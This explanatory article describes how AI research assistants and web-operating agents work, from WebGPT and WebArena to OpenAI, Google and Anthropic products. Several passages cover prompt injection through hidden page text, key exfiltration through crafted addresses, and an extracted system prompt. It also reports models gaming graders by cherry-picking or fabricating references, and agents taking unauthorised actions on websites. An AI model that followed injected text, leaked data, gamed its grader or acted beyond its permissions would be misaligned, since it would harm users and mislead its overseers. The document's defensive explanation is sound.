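# Deep research systems and website-operating agents: how AI assistants came to both study the web and act on it

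## The two kinds of web task an AI can be given

AI assistants do two kinds of work on the web. A research assistant, which several companies call "deep research", searches, reads many sources and writes a report with citations. A website-operating agent clicks, types and scrolls on a site to carry out a task, such as ordering groceries. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, offered the two as separate products, deep research and Operator. That July, it combined them in ChatGPT agent.

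OpenAI describes this split in its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Operator could scroll, click and type, but could not analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could analyse and summarise, but could not work a site's controls to refine its results or reach content behind a login. OpenAI added that many of the requests people had brought to Operator were better suited to deep research. The two kinds of task are easy to confuse because both involve opening web pages and the requests can sound alike, but "find me a hotel" should produce a suggestion, while "get me a hotel" should produce a booking.

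### The agent loop

Both kinds of system combine a language model with tools. The model is a program that produces text in response to text and, in newer versions, images. On its own it can only write, so everything else is done by the tools, which are ordinary software that carries out a command whenever the model writes one in the right form. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

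*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which can be an answer or a question.

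On the web, the result returned after each action (the observation) is a page, and its form depends on the browser. A text browser gives the model the page as text and accepts simple commands such as search, open and find. For example, the model might search for hotels near a hospital, read the list of results, open the third, find the word "cancellation", read that paragraph and search again. A visual browser gives the model a screenshot and lets it use a mouse pointer and keyboard. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model inside Operator does this. The model receives a screenshot in its prompt, uses earlier screenshots and actions to reason about the next step, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It stops when it judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

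Each new observation, such as a screenshot showing whether the menu opened, also serves as a check on the last action. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at every step to assess its progress, and that developers commonly set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of rounds, in case it never stops on its own. The agent is also limited by the model's context window, the amount the model can take in at once. Bolin points out that an agent could fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version to make room, and an agent that reads fifty long pages needs to do something similar.

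Because the loop puts the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same prompt, the model may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content the model will read, with the aim of making it act against its user's wishes. A hotel could add text to its page, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI reader to rank the hotel first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the product, lists wrong answers, actions the user never intended, and the loss of private data as possible results.

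### A text or a changed website

Bolin points out that a programming agent's output is more than its closing message, because its tool calls can change things along the way. When Codex writes "I added the file", the output is the file itself, and the message only reports it. The same applies to agents working on the web.

An AI can be asked to research something on the web or to operate a website. A research task produces a text that tells the user what they wanted to know, and the user expects nothing else to change. An operating task changes the state of a website, for example by placing an order with a shop, adding an entry to a calendar or sending a message. Such a change, outside the conversation, is a side effect. OpenAI's sample tasks for Operator's model included making a shopping list in the to-do service Todoist and a playlist of 1990s songs on Spotify. If the model reports that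 the playlist is ready but the account holds no playlist, it has failed the task, however well written the report is. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "online investigation" and "real-world action."

The distinction applies to tasks, and a single product can do both kinds. In another of OpenAI's samples, the model searched the property site Redfin for a townhouse in Seattle within a budget. This is a research task because the user wants information about houses and isn't buying one yet, even though the model gets that information by clicking on filters.

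An AI that only reads web pages can still send information out, because opening a page sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain data. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the example of a user who pastes a secret access key into a question about code. A malicious page might then induce the model to open an address containing the key, which would reveal the key to the owner of that address. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. OpenAI responded by preventing deep research from composing or visiting arbitrary addresses.

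| | Research | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Mostly text, through a text browser | Screenshots, through a visual browser |
| What it may do | Search, open pages, find passages, calculate, write | Click, type, scroll, fill in and submit forms |
| How a grader checks success | Compares the text with a known answer or a rubric | Looks at the final state of the site: does the order exist, and is it the right one? |
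| The user's login | Unnecessary on the open web; necessary for subscriptions and private files | Necessary for most tasks that touch an account |
| Undoing a mistake | The user corrects or discards the text, provided nobody has acted on it | Varies: a playlist is easy to delete, a sent email is hard to take back |

The way a grader checks success also guides training. OpenAI trained both systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, so every attempt needs a score. For deep research, OpenAI used some questions with known answers and some open-ended ones with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. Another model marked the responses.

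Operation is harder to score on live sites, because every successful attempt to buy something results in a real purchase. A test can avoid this by covering every step except the click that spends money. In a safety test described in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), for example, the task was to reach the last step of the payment process on a site that rents out computer chips. OpenAI trained Operator with both supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning. Supervised learning taught it to read a screen and press the right button; reinforcement learning then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to cope with surprises.

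Whether a user can undo a mistake depends more on the individual step than on the whole errand. When OpenAI wrote the rules for Operator, it separated tasks (what the user wants) from actions (the steps on the way), and sorted both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. In its example of buying shoes, searching for shoes and going to the checkout page are harmless, but completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong pair. The safeguard therefore belongs at the purchase, and it is usually a confirmation, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to approve a consequential action.

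Operator's standing instructions show how finely OpenAI drew this distinction. The researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and Willison (2025) published an excerpt in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The instructions told the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, but not to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. That seems a fair place to draw the line, since a user can easily empty a cart, and having to approve every click would save the user little work.

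### Logins and private data

A website usually recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small file it leaves in the browser after a login. While the cookie is valid, the browser is in a signed-in session, in which the site treats whoever controls the browser as the account's owner. An agent in such a session can read and do more or less what the owner can, without having the password.

In OpenAI's products, the user takes control of the agent's browser to type a password, then hands control back. OpenAI says it does not collect or store what the user enters during this takeover. But the session continues afterward, because cookies stay for as long as each site's policy allows or until the user deletes them. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent* recommends clearing the browser's data after sensitive work.

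Another way to give the assistant access is a connector, which links it to the user's account in a service such as Gmail. The model can then read messages, and with some connectors change things, without using the web page. In ChatGPT agent's first version, connectors were used for reading. The model could summarise an inbox through one, but the user still had to log in by takeover before it could act on the site. OpenAI later renamed connectors "apps".

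### One request, step by step

Suppose a user separately asks two AI systems to find the cheapest refundable hotel near the user's clinic for the nights of 9 and 10 March, check it against the user's calendar, and book it. One is a research assistant with only a text browser, and the other is a website-operating agent with only a visual browser.

1. Find the clinic and the hotels around it. Either system can do this alone. The research assistant reads listings and reviews on many sites. The website-operating agent types the clinic's address into a booking site and looks at the map.

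2. Get the price for those two nights. Here the research assistant probably stops. Hotel prices depend on the dates, and a booking site tends to show them only after the visitor has filled in a form, so the assistant is left with "from" prices and old articles. Many sites do write the dates into the address of the results page, and a text browser could in principle ask for that address directly, but this is the sort of thing that OpenAI's rule against composing addresses prevents. The website-operating agent enters the dates, ticks the filter for free cancellation and sorts by price.

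3. Compare the refund terms. Both can read them. This is the research assistant's home ground, because it can open the conditions of a dozen hotels, set the cancellation deadlines side by side and cite the sentence for each. The website-operating agent can scroll through the same conditions, but long comparison was what OpenAI said Operator did badly, and it may settle for the word "refundable" next to the price.

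4. Check the calendar. At its launch deep research could read only the open web and files the user had uploaded, so it would stop here unless the user uploaded a copy of the calendar. (Since February 2026 users have been able to connect it to apps, and a calendar app would cover this step.) The website-operating agent opens the calendar's site, meets the login page and asks for a takeover, after which it can read the two days off the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) did warn that the agent had trouble managing calendars, though looking at two days is a smaller job than rearranging them. If there is a clash, either system ought to end its turn with a question.

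5. Fill in the booking. The research assistant has no means of doing this; its work ended with a recommendation and a link. The website-operating agent picks the room and types the guest's name, then stops again for the card details, which the user enters by takeover. It would also call on the user for a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that some sites use to keep automated visitors out.

6. Place the order. The website-operating agent should pause for confirmation, and on approval it clicks. Until that click the user can close the browser and owe nothing. After it there is a room in the user's name and a hotel that expects a guest.

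Suppose the clinic has two branches and the system picked the wrong one in the first step. If the task was to write a report, the report gives the wrong address, and the user can spot it and ask again. If the task was to book a hotel, the system reserves a room across town from the right branch. The user can cancel for a refund if they notice before the deadline and the rate really was refundable.

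In early 2025, someone with both products could have pasted the shortlist from deep research into Operator. They would have read the list first, with a chance to catch the wrong branch. But the list would not have had reliable prices for the two nights, so Operator would have had to look up every hotel again.

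## WebGPT and WebArena, where research on the two tasks began apart

The split between OpenAI's two products began in earlier research. Researchers had spent years teaching some models to read the web and others to operate it, mostly in separate projects. WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, is an example of the first kind of work, and WebArena, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University published in July 2023, is an example of the second. Their scores are out of date because newer models have long overtaken the ones they used, but their methods explain a good deal about the products that followed.

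### WebGPT's text browser

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a text browser attached. It answered open-ended questions, such as how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues relied on Microsoft's search engine Bing to find pages and concentrated on teaching a model to use it.

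At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. It had to reply with one of these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page behind a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where the given words occur |
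| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll down or up | Moves through the page by one to three steps |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and begins the writing |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without an answer |

The browser ignored anything else the model wrote but still counted the attempt toward the limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests. Unlike Codex, which keeps adding to one long prompt, WebGPT started each step with a new prompt, so the summary was its only memory of earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using only the question and its saved quotations, so it couldn't draw on a useful page it had read but not quoted.

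### How OpenAI trained it

GPT-3 could already read and summarise text, but it had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so training began with imitation. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser, taking about 15 minutes per question, and produced around 6,000 demonstrations. OpenAI then trained the model by supervised learning to reproduce the command a contractor had given at each step.

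Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied, so OpenAI next had people compare pairs of answers to the same question. It used most of the roughly 21,500 comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A one-point lead for A corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

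The last step, called rejection sampling or best-of-n, required no more training. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced 64 answers to each question, and the system kept the one the reward model scored highest.

Nakano and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to maximise the reward model's score. People preferred the resulting model to the imitation-only version 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64 answers. Combining the two methods added little. The researchers suggested that choosing among 64 answers may have worked better partly because the web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can score what it found with hindsight.

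People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. The researchers put more weight on the first figure because the demonstrators had followed the same instructions as the model and had also supplied references. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the researchers had to remove WebGPT's for that comparison, and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

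Both figures measure preference, which depends only partly on truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, for example, WebGPT wrongly replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

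### Why WebGPT had to quote its sources

The quotations were mainly meant to help the people comparing answers. Checking a claim from scratch can require an expert, even with a search engine, but checking whether a quoted passage supports the claim is much easier. So OpenAI asked contractors to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, and did not require them to do their own research. References also let ordinary readers follow up a source.

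Nakano and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this approach. Rewarding a model for persuading graders encourages it to cherry-pick references they will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. The researchers saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. In its post on the project, OpenAI added that citations give answers "an air of authority", which can hide basic errors.

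### The warning about live web access

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues considered what a model might do if its browser could also fill in forms, and gave the example that "it could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference". The model could discover this during reinforcement learning without a human demonstration, and the better score would probably reinforce it. It would then be changing a website to make its text look better, when the user had asked only for the text.

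OpenAI judged the actual risk to be very low, because the browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. It had no command for editing Wikipedia. OpenAI's post acknowledged that even this limited access "can have side-effects". Opening a link is normally harmless, but some links trigger an action as soon as they are opened, such as certain "unsubscribe" links in emails. OpenAI did not think WebGPT was anywhere near capable of exploiting such effects dangerously, but warned that "these risks increase with model capability."

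The paper therefore argued that as models become more capable, developers should meet a higher burden of proof that web access is safe, even during training. It added that tripwire tests could help developers catch early signs of a model exploiting its access. In 2026, research agents in OpenAI's internal work did take unauthorised actions on outside websites.

### The forerunners of WebArena

Nakano and colleagues ended their survey of related work with one sentence on research into controlling browsers for purposes other than answering questions. The older of the two papers they cited there, World of Bits (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), had agents use a keyboard and mouse on stored approximations of real websites. OpenAI returned to this line of work much later. The team behind ChatGPT agent codenamed its computer-use component "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s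 new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated shop with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon. The best agent in the study bought a fully suitable item 29% of the time, compared with 59% for expert human shoppers. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presented recordings of people carrying out more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with saved snapshots of the pages for testing whether a model predicted each next action correctly.

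A simulated shop is simpler than a real one, and a snapshot limits an agent to the pages that somebody saved. An agent that took a different but valid route through a recorded task would also lose marks at each step that differed from the recording.

### WebArena's websites and tasks

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) dealt with these problems by running complete, working websites on their own machines. The four main sites were an online shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum filled with posts from Reddit, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, and the administration pages of an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals.

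A stored cookie logged the agent in to each account before it started. The accounts also had histories. The customer on the shopping site, for instance, had placed more than 35 orders over two years.

Each website ran in a container, a package of the site's software and data. If an agent deleted a post or created an account, the researchers could discard the container and restart from the original, which took between a few seconds and a minute.

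The benchmark had 812 tasks, which the researchers produced by filling in 241 templates. Some involved finding information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others involved reaching a particular page or making a change, such as posting a question, deleting reviews or updating a file. In one of the longer examples, the agent had to find Pittsburgh's art museums in Wikipedia, plan a short route between them on the map and write the route into a file on the GitLab site.

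For information tasks, the grader compared the agent's answer with a known one, and GPT-4 judged the match where the wording could vary. For tasks that changed something on the site, a program inspected the result, regardless of the steps the agent had taken. One task was to ask on the forum whether a person needs a car in New York City. The program found the latest post, checked its URL to confirm that it was in the New York section, and looked for the required words in the text.

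This is a better test of an operating agent than its closing message, but it is incomplete. The program checks only where the right change should be, so an agent that posted the question correctly but also changed something unrelated could still pass.

A few tasks were deliberately impossible. For example, the shop's website gave no telephone number, so an agent asked to find one was supposed to report that it could not.

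### GPT-4 against five graduate students

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, who attempted 170 of the tasks, completed 78.24% of those and took 110 seconds per task on average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that other groups might perform differently, since many users do not know what a merge request on GitLab is. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or task incomplete.

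GPT-4 failed some tasks because it wrongly judged them impossible. In the first version of the test, its instructions were to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 78% to 44%.

GPT-4 was also inconsistent. It completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates that the researchers checked for this. Agents improved quickly after that, and in January 2025 OpenAI reported that the model inside Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena.

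### Why the two lines of research diverged

None of these papers tries to explain why reading the web and operating websites became separate subjects, but several give reasons for their own design choices, and those reasons can provide most of an explanation.

WebGPT and WebArena presented web pages to their models differently. WebGPT's software simplified each page to text and links and replaced pictures with their written descriptions. That suits reading, but someone booking a flight also needs the date field and the button. WebArena could present a page as a screenshot, as its underlying code, or as an accessibility tree, a compact outline that lists each element with its role and text. The first GPT-4 agents used the outline and clicked a button by giving its number, so they too worked from text, which had to include the page's controls but not its appearance. Even that was a lot for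 the models of the time to process. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 1,135 elements on a page, and had a small model pick out the likely ones before a larger model chose among them.

The training data differed as well. WebGPT's demonstrations taught a model to look for evidence and quote it, while *Mind2Web* explicitly distinguished its clicking, selecting and typing from work limited to searching, following links and reading. Operating a site also left less room for error. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, observed that in tasks such as booking flights a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, leaving a learning agent with few successes to learn from. WebGPT, by contrast, could use one of its 100 actions on a pointless search and still write a good answer.

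Then there was scoring. An open-ended question has no single correct answer, so OpenAI paid people to compare answers, at about ten minutes a pair. A program can check a purchase. Yao and colleagues named this as an advantage over WebGPT, along with *WebShop*'s use of images and its wider range of actions. Their score was

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within budget) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1),

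where r_type is a number that falls when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Suppose a shopper wants waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars. That makes two attributes, one option and the price. An agent that buys suitable sneakers in the wrong colour gets 3/4, and no person has to look at the result.

The remaining reason is that Zhou and colleagues avoided the live web because CAPTCHAs, changing content and changing site settings would make it hard to compare agents fairly over time. They also noted that their own sites needed resetting only after a task that changed something, since gathering information leaves a site unchanged.

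It seems reasonable to infer that the live web is suitable for practising reading but not buying or posting. WebGPT could attempt one question 64 times and leave the web essentially unchanged. Sixty-four attempts at a purchase in a real shop could mean 64 orders, and 64 attempts at a forum post would be spam. A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning for such tasks therefore needs a site where mistakes have no real consequences. Neither Nakano and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing the web environment they used.

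Skills learned on a simulated site can carry over to real ones. Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in *WebShop* on 100 shopping instructions on Amazon and eBay, without further training. The version also trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 25% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far below its 28.7% in the simulation. But the researchers had to score every attempt on the real sites by hand.

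Developers still need good copies of websites because live sites remain hard to reset to a known starting state or isolate safely, but these copies are slow to build. *WebAnything* (October 2026) describes a system that reconstructs working websites automatically from real web addresses.

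## The deep research systems of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In late 2024, about three years after WebGPT, AI companies began to offer research assistants that work for several minutes and return a report of several pages. Google announced Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024 and describes itself as the pioneer of the category. OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a third system, Research, which is part of Anthropic's assistant Claude.

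Like WebGPT, all three systems search the web, read what they find and write an answer that links to its sources. They differ mainly in how they divide the work. OpenAI trained a single model to make every decision. Anthropic has one model split the question among several others. Google began with a planner that handed out sub-tasks, and later relied more on the kind of training OpenAI had used.

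### How a system makes a report

OpenAI and Google both added a check before the research begins, because a misunderstanding at the start can waste the whole run. OpenAI's system takes 5 to 30 minutes and asks the user clarifying questions first. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, discussed this choice in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview from about three weeks after the launch. Fulford said the model does best with a detailed request, but people don't naturally include all the details in their first message. Some users were already drafting their requests with another OpenAI model first.

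Google's system shows the user a plan to revise or approve, and starts the research only after approval (Citron, 2024, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's guide for developers, describes how this works in software. The developer's program asks for a plan, and the agent returns one instead of a report. The developer can then reply with corrections, such as a request for more about rival chips and less about the history of Google's own. The research begins when the program turns planning mode off.

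A plan gives the user more to correct than clarifying questions do, because it can also expose assumptions that the model hasn't identified as unclear.

The system then starts searching and reading. A run that OpenAI published at the launch shows how roundabout this can be. The task was to identify the nano-compound studied in an article, and it came from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require tools such as a browser. The only clues were that the article was in the 2012 conference proceedings of the journal *Scientific Reports* and that it did not mention plasmons, a kind of ripple among the electrons in a metal.

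The model's first searches led to a paper on "plasmonic crystals", which could not be the answer but showed that the journal had a category for conference proceedings. When the model had trouble with a page, it considered that the site might be blocking it or loading its content dynamically. It looked for cached copies and searched for exact phrases instead. It identified four papers in the category and traced them to a 2012 meeting of the European Materials Research Society. It then checked whether the website of a researcher connected with one of the plasmonic papers listed the others, and went on to consider papers on graphene and other materials. OpenAI cut the record there to avoid giving away the benchmark's answer.

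The record consists of short summaries of the model's reasoning, with a note wherever it searched or opened a page. In the product, a second model, o3-mini, writes these summaries, so they may not match the reasoning exactly.

The model also has to choose which sources to open. In another of OpenAI's samples, a chemist asked how mixtures of gases dissolve in glassy polymers and wanted only openly available sources. The model opened an article from the publisher MDPI after noting that it was probably free to read. An expert estimated that the report saved four hours.

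When a question needs arithmetic, deep research can write and run a short Python program. OpenAI gives the example of finding what percentage of gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The model reads the medal table on the web, and the program calculates the percentage. Deep research can also use Python to draw graphs.

Finally, the system writes the report. OpenAI's model cites particular sentences or passages, and Fulford said the team worked on citation accuracy during training. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a model that looks for themes and inconsistencies in the information it has gathered, organises the report, and criticises its own draft, sometimes several times. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent handles the citations. None of these methods guarantees that a cited page supports the claim attached to it.

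### OpenAI's single model

Fulford traced the project to early 2024, when OpenAI was having success with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The company had focused on mathematics and science, but Fulford and her colleagues thought the same training could produce a model that handled long tasks with many steps. Online research seemed a good candidate because it involves a lot of reasoning and judging between sources. She built a demonstration with her colleagues Yash Patil and Thomas Dimson, and the team began training models to browse.

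The released model was a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet launched. OpenAI trained it on new sets of browsing tasks made for research. Some tasks required the model to find a particular piece of information, and others required a full report.

On each training attempt, the model chose its own searches, page visits and calculations until it was ready to write, and a grading model then scored the response. OpenAI calls this "end-to-end" training because the score for the final response shapes every earlier decision, including when to give up on a line of search and when to stop. People therefore don't have to specify what a good search would be at each step.

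OpenAI's system card attributes even basic browsing skills to reinforcement learning on these tasks. WebGPT, by contrast, had learned its commands by imitating people.

Fulford and Tobin argued that this approach works better than joining separately built parts. Before he rejoined OpenAI, Tobin worked at a startup that tried building agents in what he considered the usual way. The developer draws a graph of operations and puts language models at some of its points. A model can choose between the available branches, but a person has fixed the overall sequence. A simple graph for comparing products might generate three search queries, summarise the top five results for each, and pass the summaries to a model that writes the report. If the summaries show that the manufacturer has renamed the product, the graph needs a branch that restarts the search under the new name, which the developer may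 not have thought to include.

Tobin said that such systems make good prototypes but fail in real use because nobody can anticipate every situation. He said their models also often make poor decisions because they were trained only on tasks that resemble those decisions. "You get what you optimize for," he told Sequoia Capital, so developers should optimise directly for the outcome.

Both of them limited the claim. Fulford thought a hand-drawn graph made sense for a specific, predictable workflow. Tobin said developers should put firm rules into ordinary code. If a model must never touch a certain database, for example, blocking access is better than training the model to stay away.

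The argument is plausible, and the *Scientific Reports* run is the kind of search that would be hard to script in advance. But the launch results can't show how much of the improvement came from end-to-end training, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Fulford said that much of the model's skill at analysis came from the underlying o3, and Tobin thought the quality of the training data was probably the largest single influence on a model's quality. A direct test would run the same o3 model, with the same browser, in a well-designed graph, but OpenAI's launch scores don't include that comparison.

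Tobin's principle also has a drawback, which Nakano and colleagues had noticed in WebGPT. A model optimised for a grader's approval may learn to persuade the grader. A score based only on the final response also doesn't measure how the model obtained it.

### The launch scores

OpenAI reported that the model behind deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scored 9.1%, and GPT-4o, the general-purpose model in ChatGPT at the time, scored 3.3%. OpenAI's table marks only deep research as having a browser and Python, so the difference reflects the tools as well as the model. Other systems overtook deep research's score within the year, and by December 2025 Google was reporting 46.4% for its own research agent.

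On GAIA, deep research beat the previous best result by a smaller margin. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, and OpenAI gave these percentages:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.6 | 67.36 |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

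With a single attempt, the average rose by less than four points. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts helped most on the hardest questions, but a user who waits half an hour for a report gets one attempt. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online. It blocked several websites to keep the model from looking up the answers, though it could block only the copies it knew about.

OpenAI also tested deep research on its own expert tasks. The model passed more of them when it was allowed more tool calls, up to a limit of around 80, although OpenAI's chart of the pass rates only goes up to 20%. A task's economic value predicted the model's success better than the number of hours a person would need. OpenAI concluded that different tasks are difficult for models and for people. A task that takes a person all day because it involves reading 60 short pages may be easy for a model.

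### Anthropic's team of agents

Anthropic's Research, as its engineers described it in June 2025, divides a question among several copies of Claude. A lead agent directs the work, and subagents do most of the searching. A run goes like this:

1. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan to a separate memory. It needs the copy because the system truncates its context window at 200,000 tokens, the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes, and the plan might otherwise disappear.
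2. It creates subagents, often three to five at once, and gives each an objective, a format for its findings, advice about tools and sources, and clear limits.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context window, considers the results after each tool call, and sends back a condensed version of what it found.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. If there are gaps, it creates more subagents or changes the plan.
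5. A citation agent takes the report and the documents and finds the place in a source that supports each claim.

The subagents can cover more material than one agent because each has its own context window. Anthropic gives the example of naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent worked through the list one search at a time and failed, but the team succeeded by dividing it up.

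On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not give the two scores, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%.

The team also cost much more. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. If every token has the same price, a team therefore costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95%.

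So much of the team's advantage may come from reading more. Anthropic more or less accepts this, writing that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its argument for using a team is that one agent can't easily use that many tokens, because its context window fills up. But Anthropic also found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 brought a bigger improvement than doubling the number of tokens available to Sonnet 3.7. This gives some support to OpenAI's emphasis on training.

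Getting the agents to work together took a lot of adjustment. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with constant updates. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains.

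Anthropic's main remedy was to rewrite the agents' instructions. The new ones included rules about effort:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Varies with the division of work |

Anthropic also told the agents to start with short, broad searches and then narrow them, because they tended to write long queries that returned few results. Running subagents at the same time and letting each use several tools at once cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

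OpenAI relied on training to produce this kind of judgement, while Anthropic studied how skilled people do research and wrote much of it down as instructions. Written instructions are quicker to change, but a small change to the lead agent's instructions could alter the subagents' behaviour in ways that Anthropic did not predict. Anthropic published some example prompts for other developers to use.

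Anthropic first tested changes to its system on about 20 realistic questions, and later used a language model to grade hundreds of reports. The model checked whether each report was complete, its claims matched the sources and its citations were correct. It also assessed the quality of the sources and whether the agents had used their tools sensibly. These automatic tests missed that the agents kept choosing pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources further down the results, such as academic papers. Human testers noticed the problem, and Anthropic added advice about source quality to the agents' instructions.

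When Anthropic published its account, the lead agent still waited for every subagent in a group to finish before it continued, so one slow search could delay the entire process. It also could not redirect a subagent halfway through, even if another had already found the answer.

Willison (2025) wrote in *Anthropic*, a note on the engineers' account, that the account had changed his mind. He had wondered why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt to a strong model usually produces something useful.

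His old objection still holds for many jobs. Anthropic warned against using teams of agents when they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, and gave most programming as an example. Research is easier to divide, because ten subagents can read ten companies' websites independently.

### Google's planner and its later versions

Google's first version combined elements of both designs. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google trained its models to plan over many steps. A planner broke the request into sub-tasks, worked out which could run at the same time, and passed them to task models. After each step, the model checked the information gathered so far for gaps and contradictions. It also had to balance thoroughness against computing costs and the user's patience.

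A report takes many model calls over several minutes, and Google says that the user should not have to start again if one of them fails. Its software therefore kept a shared record for the planner and the task models, so that the system could recover from errors. This also let users switch off their computers and come back to a finished report. Anthropic solved the same problem with regular checkpoints, and by telling an agent when one of its tools was failing so that it could try something else.

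The other problem was memory, since a session can cover hundreds of pages. Gemini could hold a million tokens in its context window, five times as many as Anthropic's lead agent. Google also added a retrieval system to help with follow-up questions. It fetches relevant passages from material the model has already read.

In 2025, Google moved Deep Research to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that was also cheaper to run, and opened the product to more users. In December it rebuilt the agent around Gemini 3 Pro. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) attributed the new version's search ability to "scaling multi-step reinforcement learning for search". This is close to OpenAI's method, but Google did not describe the training tasks or say whether the agent still used separate planner and task models.

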